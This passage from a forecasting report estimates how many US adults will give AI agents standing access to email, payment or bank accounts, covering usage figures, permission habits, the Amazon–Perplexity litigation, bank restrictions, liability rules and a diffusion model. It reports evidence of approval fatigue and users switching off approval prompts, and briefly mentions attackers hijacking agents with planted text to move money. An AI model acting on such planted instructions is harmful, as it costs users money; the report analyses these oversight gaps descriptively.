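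In the FCA's survey, 24% of adults said they would use an AI that watches their bank account, but only 13% agreed to give an AI access. The history of aggregators suggests that most of the 24% would accept the connection if the service required it, so a forecast should start close to 24% rather than at 13%. Applying the follow-through rates of 24% and 60% to that starting point gives a rough estimate of 6% to 14% of adults. The upper figure is about the share of British accounts that had a data connection in use after eight years of open banking, so an early forecast for agents that read bank accounts should stay in the lower half of that range.

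## How many people already delegate, and how their permissions widen

Companies often announce how many people use their agents, but rarely how many have given those agents access to their accounts. Someone can use an agent every week to build spreadsheets without connecting it to any account, and someone who stopped using an agent months ago may have left it connected to their inbox. A forecaster therefore has to estimate current delegation from user counts and from what those users ask their agents to do.

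### The rise and fall of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to carry out tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information, it peaked around its launch at four million weekly users among paying subscribers, about 11% of the 35 million subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. A few months later it had fewer than one million weekly users, which would be under 3% if the number of subscribers hadn't changed.

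OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, which would have been 68 million of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The agent's four million users were 0.6% of that total. The 11% figure is higher because it is a share of paying users only, and most weekly users paid nothing.

A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that operates a browser. This is one anonymous person's view, and distrust or poor performance could also have driven people away. But that explanation fits the history of password managers, where lack of need put off more people than distrust did.

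Many people who try an agent at launch are only curious, so the number still using it a few months later is a better basis for a forecast than the launch count. The launch count is more useful for estimating how many accounts agents can still access, because people can stop using an agent without disconnecting their accounts.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's next agents grew much faster. Codex began as a tool for programmers. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, carries out office tasks across a person's files and apps. The earliest counts below come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, on a Chinese financial news site, and Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). The later counts come from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*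 (2026) and *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex | 董 |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| Early June | Over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| Late September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | IT之家 |

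ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The 35 million were about 2.9% of those users, nearly five times the share ChatGPT Agent reached at its peak.

Some of this growth came from adding agents to apps people already used. 董 reports that OpenAI merged the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app on the day ChatGPT Work came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to do more with the agents. Built-in password managers spread in much the same way, by reaching people who hadn't looked for one.

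Use is also spreading beyond software developers. In June about 20% of Codex users, or roughly a million people, were office and other knowledge workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues also found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use grew fastest outside software development. Use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere, so the habits of an AI company's staff are a poor guide to other people's.

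These are OpenAI's own figures. The Next Web warns that a weekly count doesn't show how many people pay or how many will return once a new model loses its novelty. A bigger problem for this forecast is that people can use an agent every week without giving it access to an account. A programmer may give Codex access only to a folder of code. ChatGPT Work can connect to services such as Slack and Google Drive, but many of those accounts belong to an employer, and the forecast question excludes connections that an employer manages.

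### Agents for personal accounts

Meta's Muse is more relevant here because people use it for their own email, shopping and payments. On 21 October 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). That took about a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

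Fewer people use Muse regularly. A few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people used it in some way each week and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The other million or so may include people who only opened the app and people whose Muse was working on tasks they had set earlier. In October Zuckerberg said that about 25% of those who had set up Muse used it daily, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That would be about 2.5 million people.

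Сизов reports that Zuckerberg also said connecting email and calendars is among the popular uses, and that Plaid, whose connector Muse uses for purchases, told Meta it had never seen such activity with the connector on any other service. Neither remark comes with a number. "Activity" could mean that many people connected a bank account or that fewer people used their connections heavily. Zuckerberg was also speaking to investors whom Meta wants to impress.

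The evidence on purchases is just as hard to convert into a share of users. Сизов's wording could mean either that over a quarter of engaged users had bought something through Muse or that over a quarter of buyers averaged more than $200 per purchase. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that demand led Zuckerberg to ask Stripe to raise credit limits, which is evidence of large purchases but not of many buyers. Agents still account for little of all shopping. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at under 1%, though it is unclear which payments the figure covers.

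OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, can send emails and make purchases if the user gives it access to the right accounts. It launched in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and OpenAI extended it to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It is also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so the December change probably made Dots available to tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom are missing from counts made in the autumn.

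The delay was due more to cost than to demand. An OpenAI executive told Fortune in November that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that wider release would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now says that one of its newer models costs about one-seventh as much as an earlier one on demanding everyday tasks. Low use in 2026 therefore reflects price and availability as well as reluctance, and a forecast that attributes it all to reluctance will be too low.

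Company counts also leave out some delegation, such as when people run agents like OpenClaw on their own computers, outside any subscription. Browser agents are hard to track over time because the products change. For example, OpenAI began phasing out its Atlas browser in July 2026.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

The best record of how people use a browser agent comes from Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2025. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of queries from millions of Comet users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of its six authors work at Perplexity, and the sixth is at Harvard.

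Perplexity released Comet on 9 July to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. Everyone else could download it from 2 October. Users in the July group were twice as likely to use the agent as those in the October group, and on average each made nine times as many agent queries.

The July group had about 15 weeks to use the agent and the October group had three, so those numbers may exaggerate how much keener the early users were. If the queries cover each group's whole time on Comet, the July group made about 1.8 times as many per person per day (9/5). Twice as many of them used the agent at all, so each agent user in the July group made slightly fewer queries per day than one in the October group (1.8/2 = 0.9). Later users may therefore be less likely to try an agent but use it about as much once they do.

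Agent users were not typical of the public. Digital technology workers made up 28% of them, and adding people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship brought the total to over 70%. Use was also higher in richer and better-educated countries. A share measured among Comet users would almost certainly overstate the share among all adults.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the queries of 100,000 agent users by purpose.

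| Purpose | Share of agent queries |
|---|---|
| Help with courses | 13% |
| Shopping for goods | 9% |
| Research | 8% |
| Editing documents and forms | 8% |
| Account management | 7% |
| Social media and messaging | 7% |

Account management covers logging in, changing settings, managing files and summarising account information. Email was not among the largest categories. It belongs to a group of productivity tasks that made up 36% of queries. Apart from document editing and account management, the group has seven categories, including email, calendars, and investments and banking. Together these seven made up 21% of queries, an average of at most 3% each. Much of the shopping probably needed no account, since product searches made up 6% of all queries.

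These percentages count queries, and the share of people who ever use the agent for a given purpose must be higher. If 7% of queries involve account management and each query is independent, someone who makes ten queries has a 52% chance of asking for it at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The true chance is lower because people tend to stick to the same kinds of task. Over time, though, queries shifted from travel and media to productivity, learning and careers, so experienced users may have more reason to give an agent access to their email and other accounts.

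### What the tools allow

Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools and found growing use of those that let agents act. Stein attributed most of this growth to general-purpose tools, such as ones that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the packages that hold these tools but couldn't see whether an agent ever ran a tool after someone downloaded it. Even for developers, the trend is therefore a better measure of what agents are able to do than of what they actually do.

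Developers sometimes get tools for connecting agents to accounts before consumers do. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to Claude four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT four months after that. A forecaster could track the most downloaded developer tools for email and payments to see which connections may reach consumer products within a year.

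### An estimate of the current level

The figures from Muse and OpenAI allow a rough estimate of how many US adults already have an agent with standing permission to act in their own email, payment or bank accounts.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults with a Muse account | 9 million | 9 million | 9 million |
| Share who gave it this power | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| **Muse delegators** | **1.8 million** | **3.6 million** | **6.3 million** |
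| US users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | 7 million | 10.5 million | 17.5 million |
| Share who gave them this power | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| **Codex and ChatGPT Work delegators** | **0.4 million** | **1.6 million** | **5.3 million** |
| **Total** | **2.2 million** | **5.2 million** | **11.6 million** |
| **Share of 270 million adults** | **0.8%** | **1.9%** | **4.3%** |

The figure of 9 million is based on the assumption that Americans make up about nine-tenths of Muse users in the two countries. The shares of Muse users who gave it this power are guesses. The low one is a little under the share who use Muse daily, and the high one is based on the assumption that most people who set up an agent for email and shopping connected an account for at least one of them. For OpenAI's agents, the estimates are based on 20%, 30% or 50% of the 35 million users being in the United States. The high figure comes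 from Stein, who traced about half of tool downloads to the country, though the data came from a package index used mostly in the West. The shares of users who gave these agents power over a personal account are lower than for Muse because so much of the agents' use is for work.

Adding the two companies' totals counts people who use both companies' agents twice, which raises the estimate. The estimate also leaves out Dots, Claude, Comet and OpenClaw, which lowers it. A starting level of about 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%, allows for both errors. The settings survey proposed at the start would replace nearly all of this guesswork.

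### How permissions widen with use

Many people stop checking what an agent does once they have let it act. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running many commands. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let it approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

The doubling may overstate how much any one person changes. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may use it less or stop, which would leave a more trusting group among experienced users. A study that followed the same people from their first session could separate this effect from changes in individual behavior. The distinction matters less for forecasting how many agents act unchecked, since the share rises either way.

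Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they were evidently willing to say no when a question seemed worth reading.

A test with 1,053 paid professional testers is stronger evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without looking after too many requests. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better.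 But the low stakes can't explain the drop during a session, because they were the same throughout.

Many users also reduced the number of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off entirely. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. This figure overestimates how many people let the agent do anything without asking, because clicking "don't ask again" can leave other prompts in place.

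In June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. If those are shares of all users, almost half had removed most of the protection, but if they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% had (0.48 × 49.5). Few of these users may have realised how much a narrow-looking rule allowed.

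Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look ineffective. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans run by default in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces most approval prompts. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some would see a message inviting them to switch. In October Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans.

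After that change, the share of sessions without permission prompts no longer measures how much users trust the agent, because a new user may let it act without asking by leaving a setting unchanged. Figures from before August 2026 are therefore more useful for studying people's choices, and later figures for estimating how many agents act without asking.

### Do developers' habits carry over?

Programmers have more reason to be relaxed about permissions than someone connecting a bank account, because they can usually undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of their code. They also face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, while someone who approves two purchases a week would take nearly six months to see 50 and would have time to think about each one. But an agent that sorts a crowded inbox could produce 50 prompts in a morning, so fatigue will probably depend more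 on the task than on whether the user writes code.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before, but according to Meta it still checks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. This should reduce the number of prompts and make each one more like the plans that Claude Code users read and often rejected. We therefore can't assume that Muse users will widen permissions for purchases at the same rate as programmers do for shell commands.

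The permission study by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since people gave lasting permission outside programming, but less freely when money was involved.

A reasonable working assumption is that developers' habits carry over to the public fully for low-risk actions, such as labelling email, and only partly for sending, buying and transferring. Suppose 10% of the public's delegators let an agent take these latter actions without asking at first, half the rate among new Claude Code users. If experience then has half the effect it had on those users, the share rises to 15% instead of 20%. With 2% of adults delegating, 0.2% to 0.3% of adults would have an agent that can send email or spend their money without asking.

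A change of default could make that estimate far too low. If the makers of personal agents set them to stop asking before consequential actions, and 60% of delegators kept the new setting, the share would rise to 1.2% of adults even if no one new connected an account. Forecasts of how many agents act without asking therefore have to include the chance that a few companies change a setting, while forecasts of how many people delegate can rely on habits changing slowly.

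## What platforms, banks and liability rules allow

If the company that hosts an account blocks agents, its customers can't give them access, however willing they are. A forecast therefore needs an upper limit that depends on shops, banks and the law as well as on users.

The cap depends on which accounts people want to connect. The estimates below start with 100 adults who would each let an agent act in at least one email, payment or bank account. Suppose 65 would connect email, 25 would connect a payment account but not email, and 10 would connect only a bank account. This split is a guess, though email is already a popular use of Muse.

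### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shopped inside customers' logged-in Amazon accounts without being identified to Amazon as an agent. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the agent in Comet's "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website (SCC Online, 2026). Amazon could then have blocked the agent.

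Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). In her view, customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

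On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court treated the agent as a tool. Comet runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's machine communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

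The ruling protects agents less than it seems to. The judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, and they left open claims for breach of contract. They also suggested that the outcome could be different if a developer's own servers communicated directly with the website. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, and ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, so the decision about Comet may not protect either of them.

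The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users now see a pop-up telling them that the agent breaches terms they agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

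### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. When someone sends a friend to collect a parcel, the friend exercises the owner's existing right to collect it and needs no new right from the post office. An agent in a user's account likewise exercises the user's existing right. A platform that wants to exclude the agent should therefore have to identify a concrete harm and choose the least restrictive way to prevent it.

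Pattison and colleagues' argument requires agents to identify themselves and the person they act for. Comet did not do this, and Amazon says that Muse doesn't either, so both could fail the test even if courts adopted it.

Platforms give several reasons for refusing agents. One is security, because agents that behave like customers make it harder to spot thieves who do the same. Zhang and Xu accept this point and add that agent makers will invest too little in safety when other people bear part of the harm from a failure. Another reason is the load on the platforms' computers. In 2000 a court barred an auction aggregator whose program generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. An agent adds little load if it opens only the pages its user would have opened anyway, but it could add a lot if it compares 500 products for every purchase.

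Agents may also cost platforms advertising revenue. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, and an agent has no reason to browse sponsored products. This gives Amazon a motive to refuse even safe agents, so Pattison and colleagues would require platforms to justify each restriction.

The reply based on contract is harder to answer because it disputes the premise that customers are entitled to use their accounts through an agent. If they agreed to terms that ban agents, they never had that right. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app is a business seeking its own customers, while an agent acts for someone who already has an account. But the contract reply probably describes current US law well, and Pattison and colleagues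 mainly argue that the law should change.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which platforms could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met checkable standards for security, user consent and record-keeping. They tested the idea in simulations, where it beat leaving the decision entirely to platforms or to users. But they chose the simulations' parameters themselves, so the results illustrate the theory and don't measure any real dispute.

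Amazon's ban lowers the forecast only slightly, because the forecast question covers email, payment and bank accounts but not shopping accounts. The effect is indirect, since an agent with a payment card is less useful if it can't shop at Amazon. If that put off a fifth of the 25 people who would connect only a payment account, the cap would fall by 5. If Amazon wins its contract claim, other large shops will probably enforce similar terms, and the loss could double to 10. A deal between Amazon and an agent maker would remove most of the loss.

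### Banks that keep agents out

Banks are now trying to keep agents out, as they once did with aggregators. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, but customers can still give some open banking providers read-only access, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents as well. By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

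The banks also have a commercial motive for the restriction. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost banks money. The restriction may therefore outlast the safety problems that banks cite for it.

If these four banks hold the accounts of 40% of the people who would let an agent move money, they reduce the number who can delegate a bank account by 40%. The headline forecast changes far less, because only 10 of the 100 people depend on a bank account to count as delegators. The cap therefore falls by 4 people, or by 10 if every bank follows. A shared standard for approving agents' payments would reverse much of this reduction.

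A refusal by email providers would matter much more, because 65 of the 100 people would connect email. Gmail users can currently connect outside agents such as ChatGPT. If Google and Microsoft blocked outside agents, most of those 65 people would have to use their provider's own agent or none, and a forecaster would need to revise the whole estimate.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers bank transfers and debit cards, gives bank customers in the United States strong protection against thieves. Someone whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they report it later. But if they don't report the theft within 60 days of receiving a statement that shows it, no limit applies to transfers made after those 60 days.

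These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, and the Act's definition leaves out most mistakes by an agent that the user willingly gave access. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without authority and the customer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion even to a relative or colleague who spends more than the customer allowed.

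If an agent with a $100 budget for shoes spends $300, the customer probably bears the loss however the law classifies the agent, unless the shop accepts a return or the agent's maker offers compensation. The customer made the payment if the law treats the agent as a tool, as the appeals court did under the anti-hacking law, and gave someone else access if the law treats the agent or its maker as a separate person.

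Credit cards work in a similar way. Federal law limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 put more weight on whether the customer consented to the particular payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to cover the first £35. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive has nearly the same rules, with a €50 limit. But customers can be liable for the whole loss if they break the rules for keeping their credentials safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence. Giving a banking password to an agent against the bank's terms could count as such a breach.

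| What happened | Who probably pays in the US (bank transfer or debit card) | Who probably pays in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card | The bank, above $50 if the customer reports it promptly | The bank, above £35 |
| The agent buys the wrong item within its budget | The customer | The customer |
| The agent exceeds its budget | The customer | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
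| An outsider hijacks the agent | Unclear | Unclear |

It is unclear whether a payment made by a hijacked agent counts as authorised, because the customer gave access to the agent but not to the attacker. American rules treat a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal obtained the card or code by fraud, and in both countries the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. But if an attacker tricks the agent with planted text, the agent still makes the payment with access the customer gave it. A bank could argue that this is no different from a customer giving access to a careless relative who falls for a scam.

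Asking the user to confirm each payment makes it clearer who is liable, and it is often the user. Someone who clicks "approve" on a purchase has authorised it, even if they didn't read the details.

#### The banks' warning and the regulators' response

In September 2026, six large international banks jointly warned that shopping agents could expose card details, weaken payment security and spread faster than consumer protections. They also issued a set of principles for the industry (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). In June 2026, two industry leaders told a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

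Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that by November major US banks were warning customers that they could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. In early December California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Financial services lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, Law360 reports.

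Liability rules probably deter few users directly. Most people won't read the terms, and the experiment by Athey and colleagues suggests that explaining them would change little. A reasonable adjustment is to lower the cap by 2 of the 100 people and cut the share who let an agent pay without asking by about 15%, since those users have the most to lose. Both reductions are judgements, and a widely reported case in which a bank refused to refund an emptied account could make them several times larger.

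A rule that made banks pay would give customers less to fear, but it would also give banks more reason to keep agents out. It would clearly raise the forecast only if it also required banks to admit agents that met some standard, as Zhang and Xu propose.

### Payment credentials with built-in limits

Payment companies are offering ways for agents to pay without the user's card number or banking password. These methods reduce how much a faulty agent can spend. Some also let shops recognise the agent, which would address one of Amazon's objections to Muse.

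| Scheme | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's Link wallet | Live | The user approved every purchase at launch, and a token covers one seller, a maximum amount and a limited time |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Announced in April 2025, with a plan to reach all US cardholders by that year's holidays | A card token tied to a registered agent and the user's consent |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Announced in April 2025, with purchases by real users that year | A card token for an agent the user has chosen, with spending limits and conditions |
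| Agent Payments Protocol | A specification that wallets and shops must build into their products | A signed mandate with a budget, allowed payees and dates |
| UK variable recurring payments | Live, mostly between a customer's own accounts | An end date and a maximum amount per period |

Availability is well ahead of use, as AI's tiny share of Black Friday payments suggests.

Even so, these schemes should raise the forecast. In the Exploding Topics survey, far more people would cap spending at $20 or $50 than would allow more than $100. A limit that the card network enforces lets the larger group set the kind of cap they chose. Britain's experience with open banking also suggests that people readily accept narrow payment permissions.

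A reasonable allowance is to add 10 people to the original 100, with a range of 0 to 20. The addition would be close to 0 if most schemes issue a new credential for each purchase, because the forecast question counts only standing access. The most likely reason for it to approach 20 is that a large wallet provider or card issuer connects agents by default, with a low preset spending limit.

With the central allowances, the cap is 99 of the original 100 (100 − 5 − 4 − 2 + 10), so the headline forecast needs almost no adjustment. But the mix of accounts changes. More delegators will have an agent that can spend a limited amount from a wallet, and about 40% fewer will have one that can move money out of a bank account.

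## Combining the evidence into a forecast

The forecast is for the share of US adults who, on 31 December 2028, will have an agent with standing power to act in one of their own email, payment or bank accounts. The share is now about 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%. The surveys and precedents imply different ceilings and growth rates, so a forecaster needs a way to combine them.

### Why recent growth can't simply continue

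The easiest method is to assume that recent growth will continue. OpenAI's Codex had over 5 million weekly users on 2 June 2026, and Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million on 29 September. That is a sevenfold rise in 119 days, or a doubling about every six weeks. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 34 times as many as 35 million. At the same rate, the agents would reach that number in

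ln(34.3) / ln(7) × 119 days ≈ 216 days.

Every ChatGPT user would therefore be using an agent by early May 2027, and by the end of August the agents would have more users than there are people on Earth.

Extrapolating the growth in agents' purchases gives an even stranger result. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders with the fraud-prevention company's merchants in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Yet *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders. If that share rose 197-fold each year, it would reach about 3% in 2027 and an impossible figure of over 600% in 2028.

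Growth has to slow as a product runs out of people who want it, and this may have already happened to chatbots in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), the share of Americans who used AI tools at least once or twice a week was 36.5% in early summer 2025 and 38.9% in November. ChatGPT's worldwide user count doubled between January and August of that year. A forecast for American adults therefore needs a ceiling, and worldwide user counts are a poor guide to it.

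### The Bass model

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the Bass model, which dates from 1969. In this model, people adopt a product either on their own or by imitating others. The share of eventual adopters who have adopted it after t years is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)),

where p measures adoption on one's own and q measures adoption by imitation. Multiplying F by the ceiling, m, gives the share of the whole population.

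The formula assumes that eventual adopters who haven't yet joined do so at a yearly rate of p + qF, where F is the share who already have. Textbook averages are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At launch F is zero, so the rate is 3% a year. Once 15% have joined, imitation adds 0.38 × 0.15, or 5.7 percentage points, which raises the rate to 8.7%. With these values, growth is fastest after about six years, then slows because fewer people are left to join.

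With these averages, F is about 15% after three years and 33% after five. The share of the population then depends on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Share of people after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 12% |
| 70% | 11% | 23% |

The basic model leaves out price and marketing, as the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* point out. This matters a lot for agents, since OpenAI cut the price of access to its agent Dots from $100 to $20 a month in a single day. The model also assumes that people never stop using the product. That would be a bad assumption for forecasting how many people use agents, but it matters less here because the question counts connections that people have forgotten about.

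### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Doubling the ceiling doubles the forecast, but early adoption doesn't reveal how high the ceiling is. A small group of keen people and a large group of hesitant ones produce nearly the same early growth. The table compares two such groups, both with q = 0.38 and a start in July 2025, when ChatGPT Agent and Comet came out.

| Date | Ceiling 35%, p = 0.03 | Ceiling 70%, p = 0.015 |
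|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| End of 2026 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| End of 2028 | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Mid-2030 | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| Mid-2035 | 28.4% | 46.1% |

Even at the end of 2028, these curves would be too close together to distinguish with a survey of 2,000 people, which would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The current level and the speed of growth therefore matter more than the ceiling for a 2028 forecast, but by 2035 the ceiling matters most.

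Fitting the model to early data also produces systematic errors. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations and found that the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for every 10% rise in observed adoption. The estimate was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. In simulations with realistic data, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q could be 30% too high. A forecaster who fits the model to 2026 data on agent adoption will probably conclude that adoption is growing fast and is already near its ceiling.

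More complicated models don't solve the problem. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews models that include prices and successive product generations, both of which matter for agents. But in a test on six innovations, adding parameters made the estimates drift more as new data came in. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the early data.

### Choosing and weighting the ceilings

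The two precedents already have ceilings for power to act, but one still has to be worked out from the surveys. In the FCA's survey, 30% would use an AI that acts with permission. Correcting this figure for refusers who relent, in the same way as Visa's, adds about 5 points if lack of use is the main obstacle and 18 points if worry is, which brings the total willing to 35% or 48%.

If 35% of people are willing to give an agent access and 24% of them follow through, the low ceiling is 8%. If 60% of them follow through, the central ceiling is 21%. For the high ceiling, we assume that all of the 48% eventually connect an account.

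| Evidence | Weight | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aggregators | 40% | 22% | 32% | 57% |
| Password managers | 30% | 35% | 42% | 60% |
| Corrected surveys | 30% | 8% | 21% | 48% |
| **Weighted average** | | **22%** | **32%** | **55%** |

Aggregators get the most weight because their customers have let an outside company into accounts that hold money. Password managers cover more accounts but never act in them. The surveys are the only evidence about AI itself, but they depend on two corrections that are mostly guesswork.

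These weights are judgements, but changing them makes little difference. Equal weights also give 32%, and giving any one source half the weight keeps the central ceiling between 29% and 34%. The bigger risk is that all three sources are wrong in the same way. Both precedents use the FCA's ratios to convert estimates for any access into estimates for power to act, so an error in that survey would affect every row. Averaging also hides disagreement between the sources. If the surveys are right and the precedents are misleading, the ceiling could be well below 22%.

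Platform bans, bank restrictions, liability and safer payment methods nearly cancel out in the headline forecast, so the central ceiling stays at 32%.

Past products can also supply p and q. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of diffusion models and used a Bayesian method to combine the results with data on a new product. The forecaster starts from the average of past cases and adjusts it as data on the new product accumulate. Agents have almost no such data yet, so the middle case below uses the textbook averages.

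### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below illustrate the method. Their probabilities are untested judgements. Each case stands for a range of outcomes: below 4% of adults, 4% to 10%, and above 10%.

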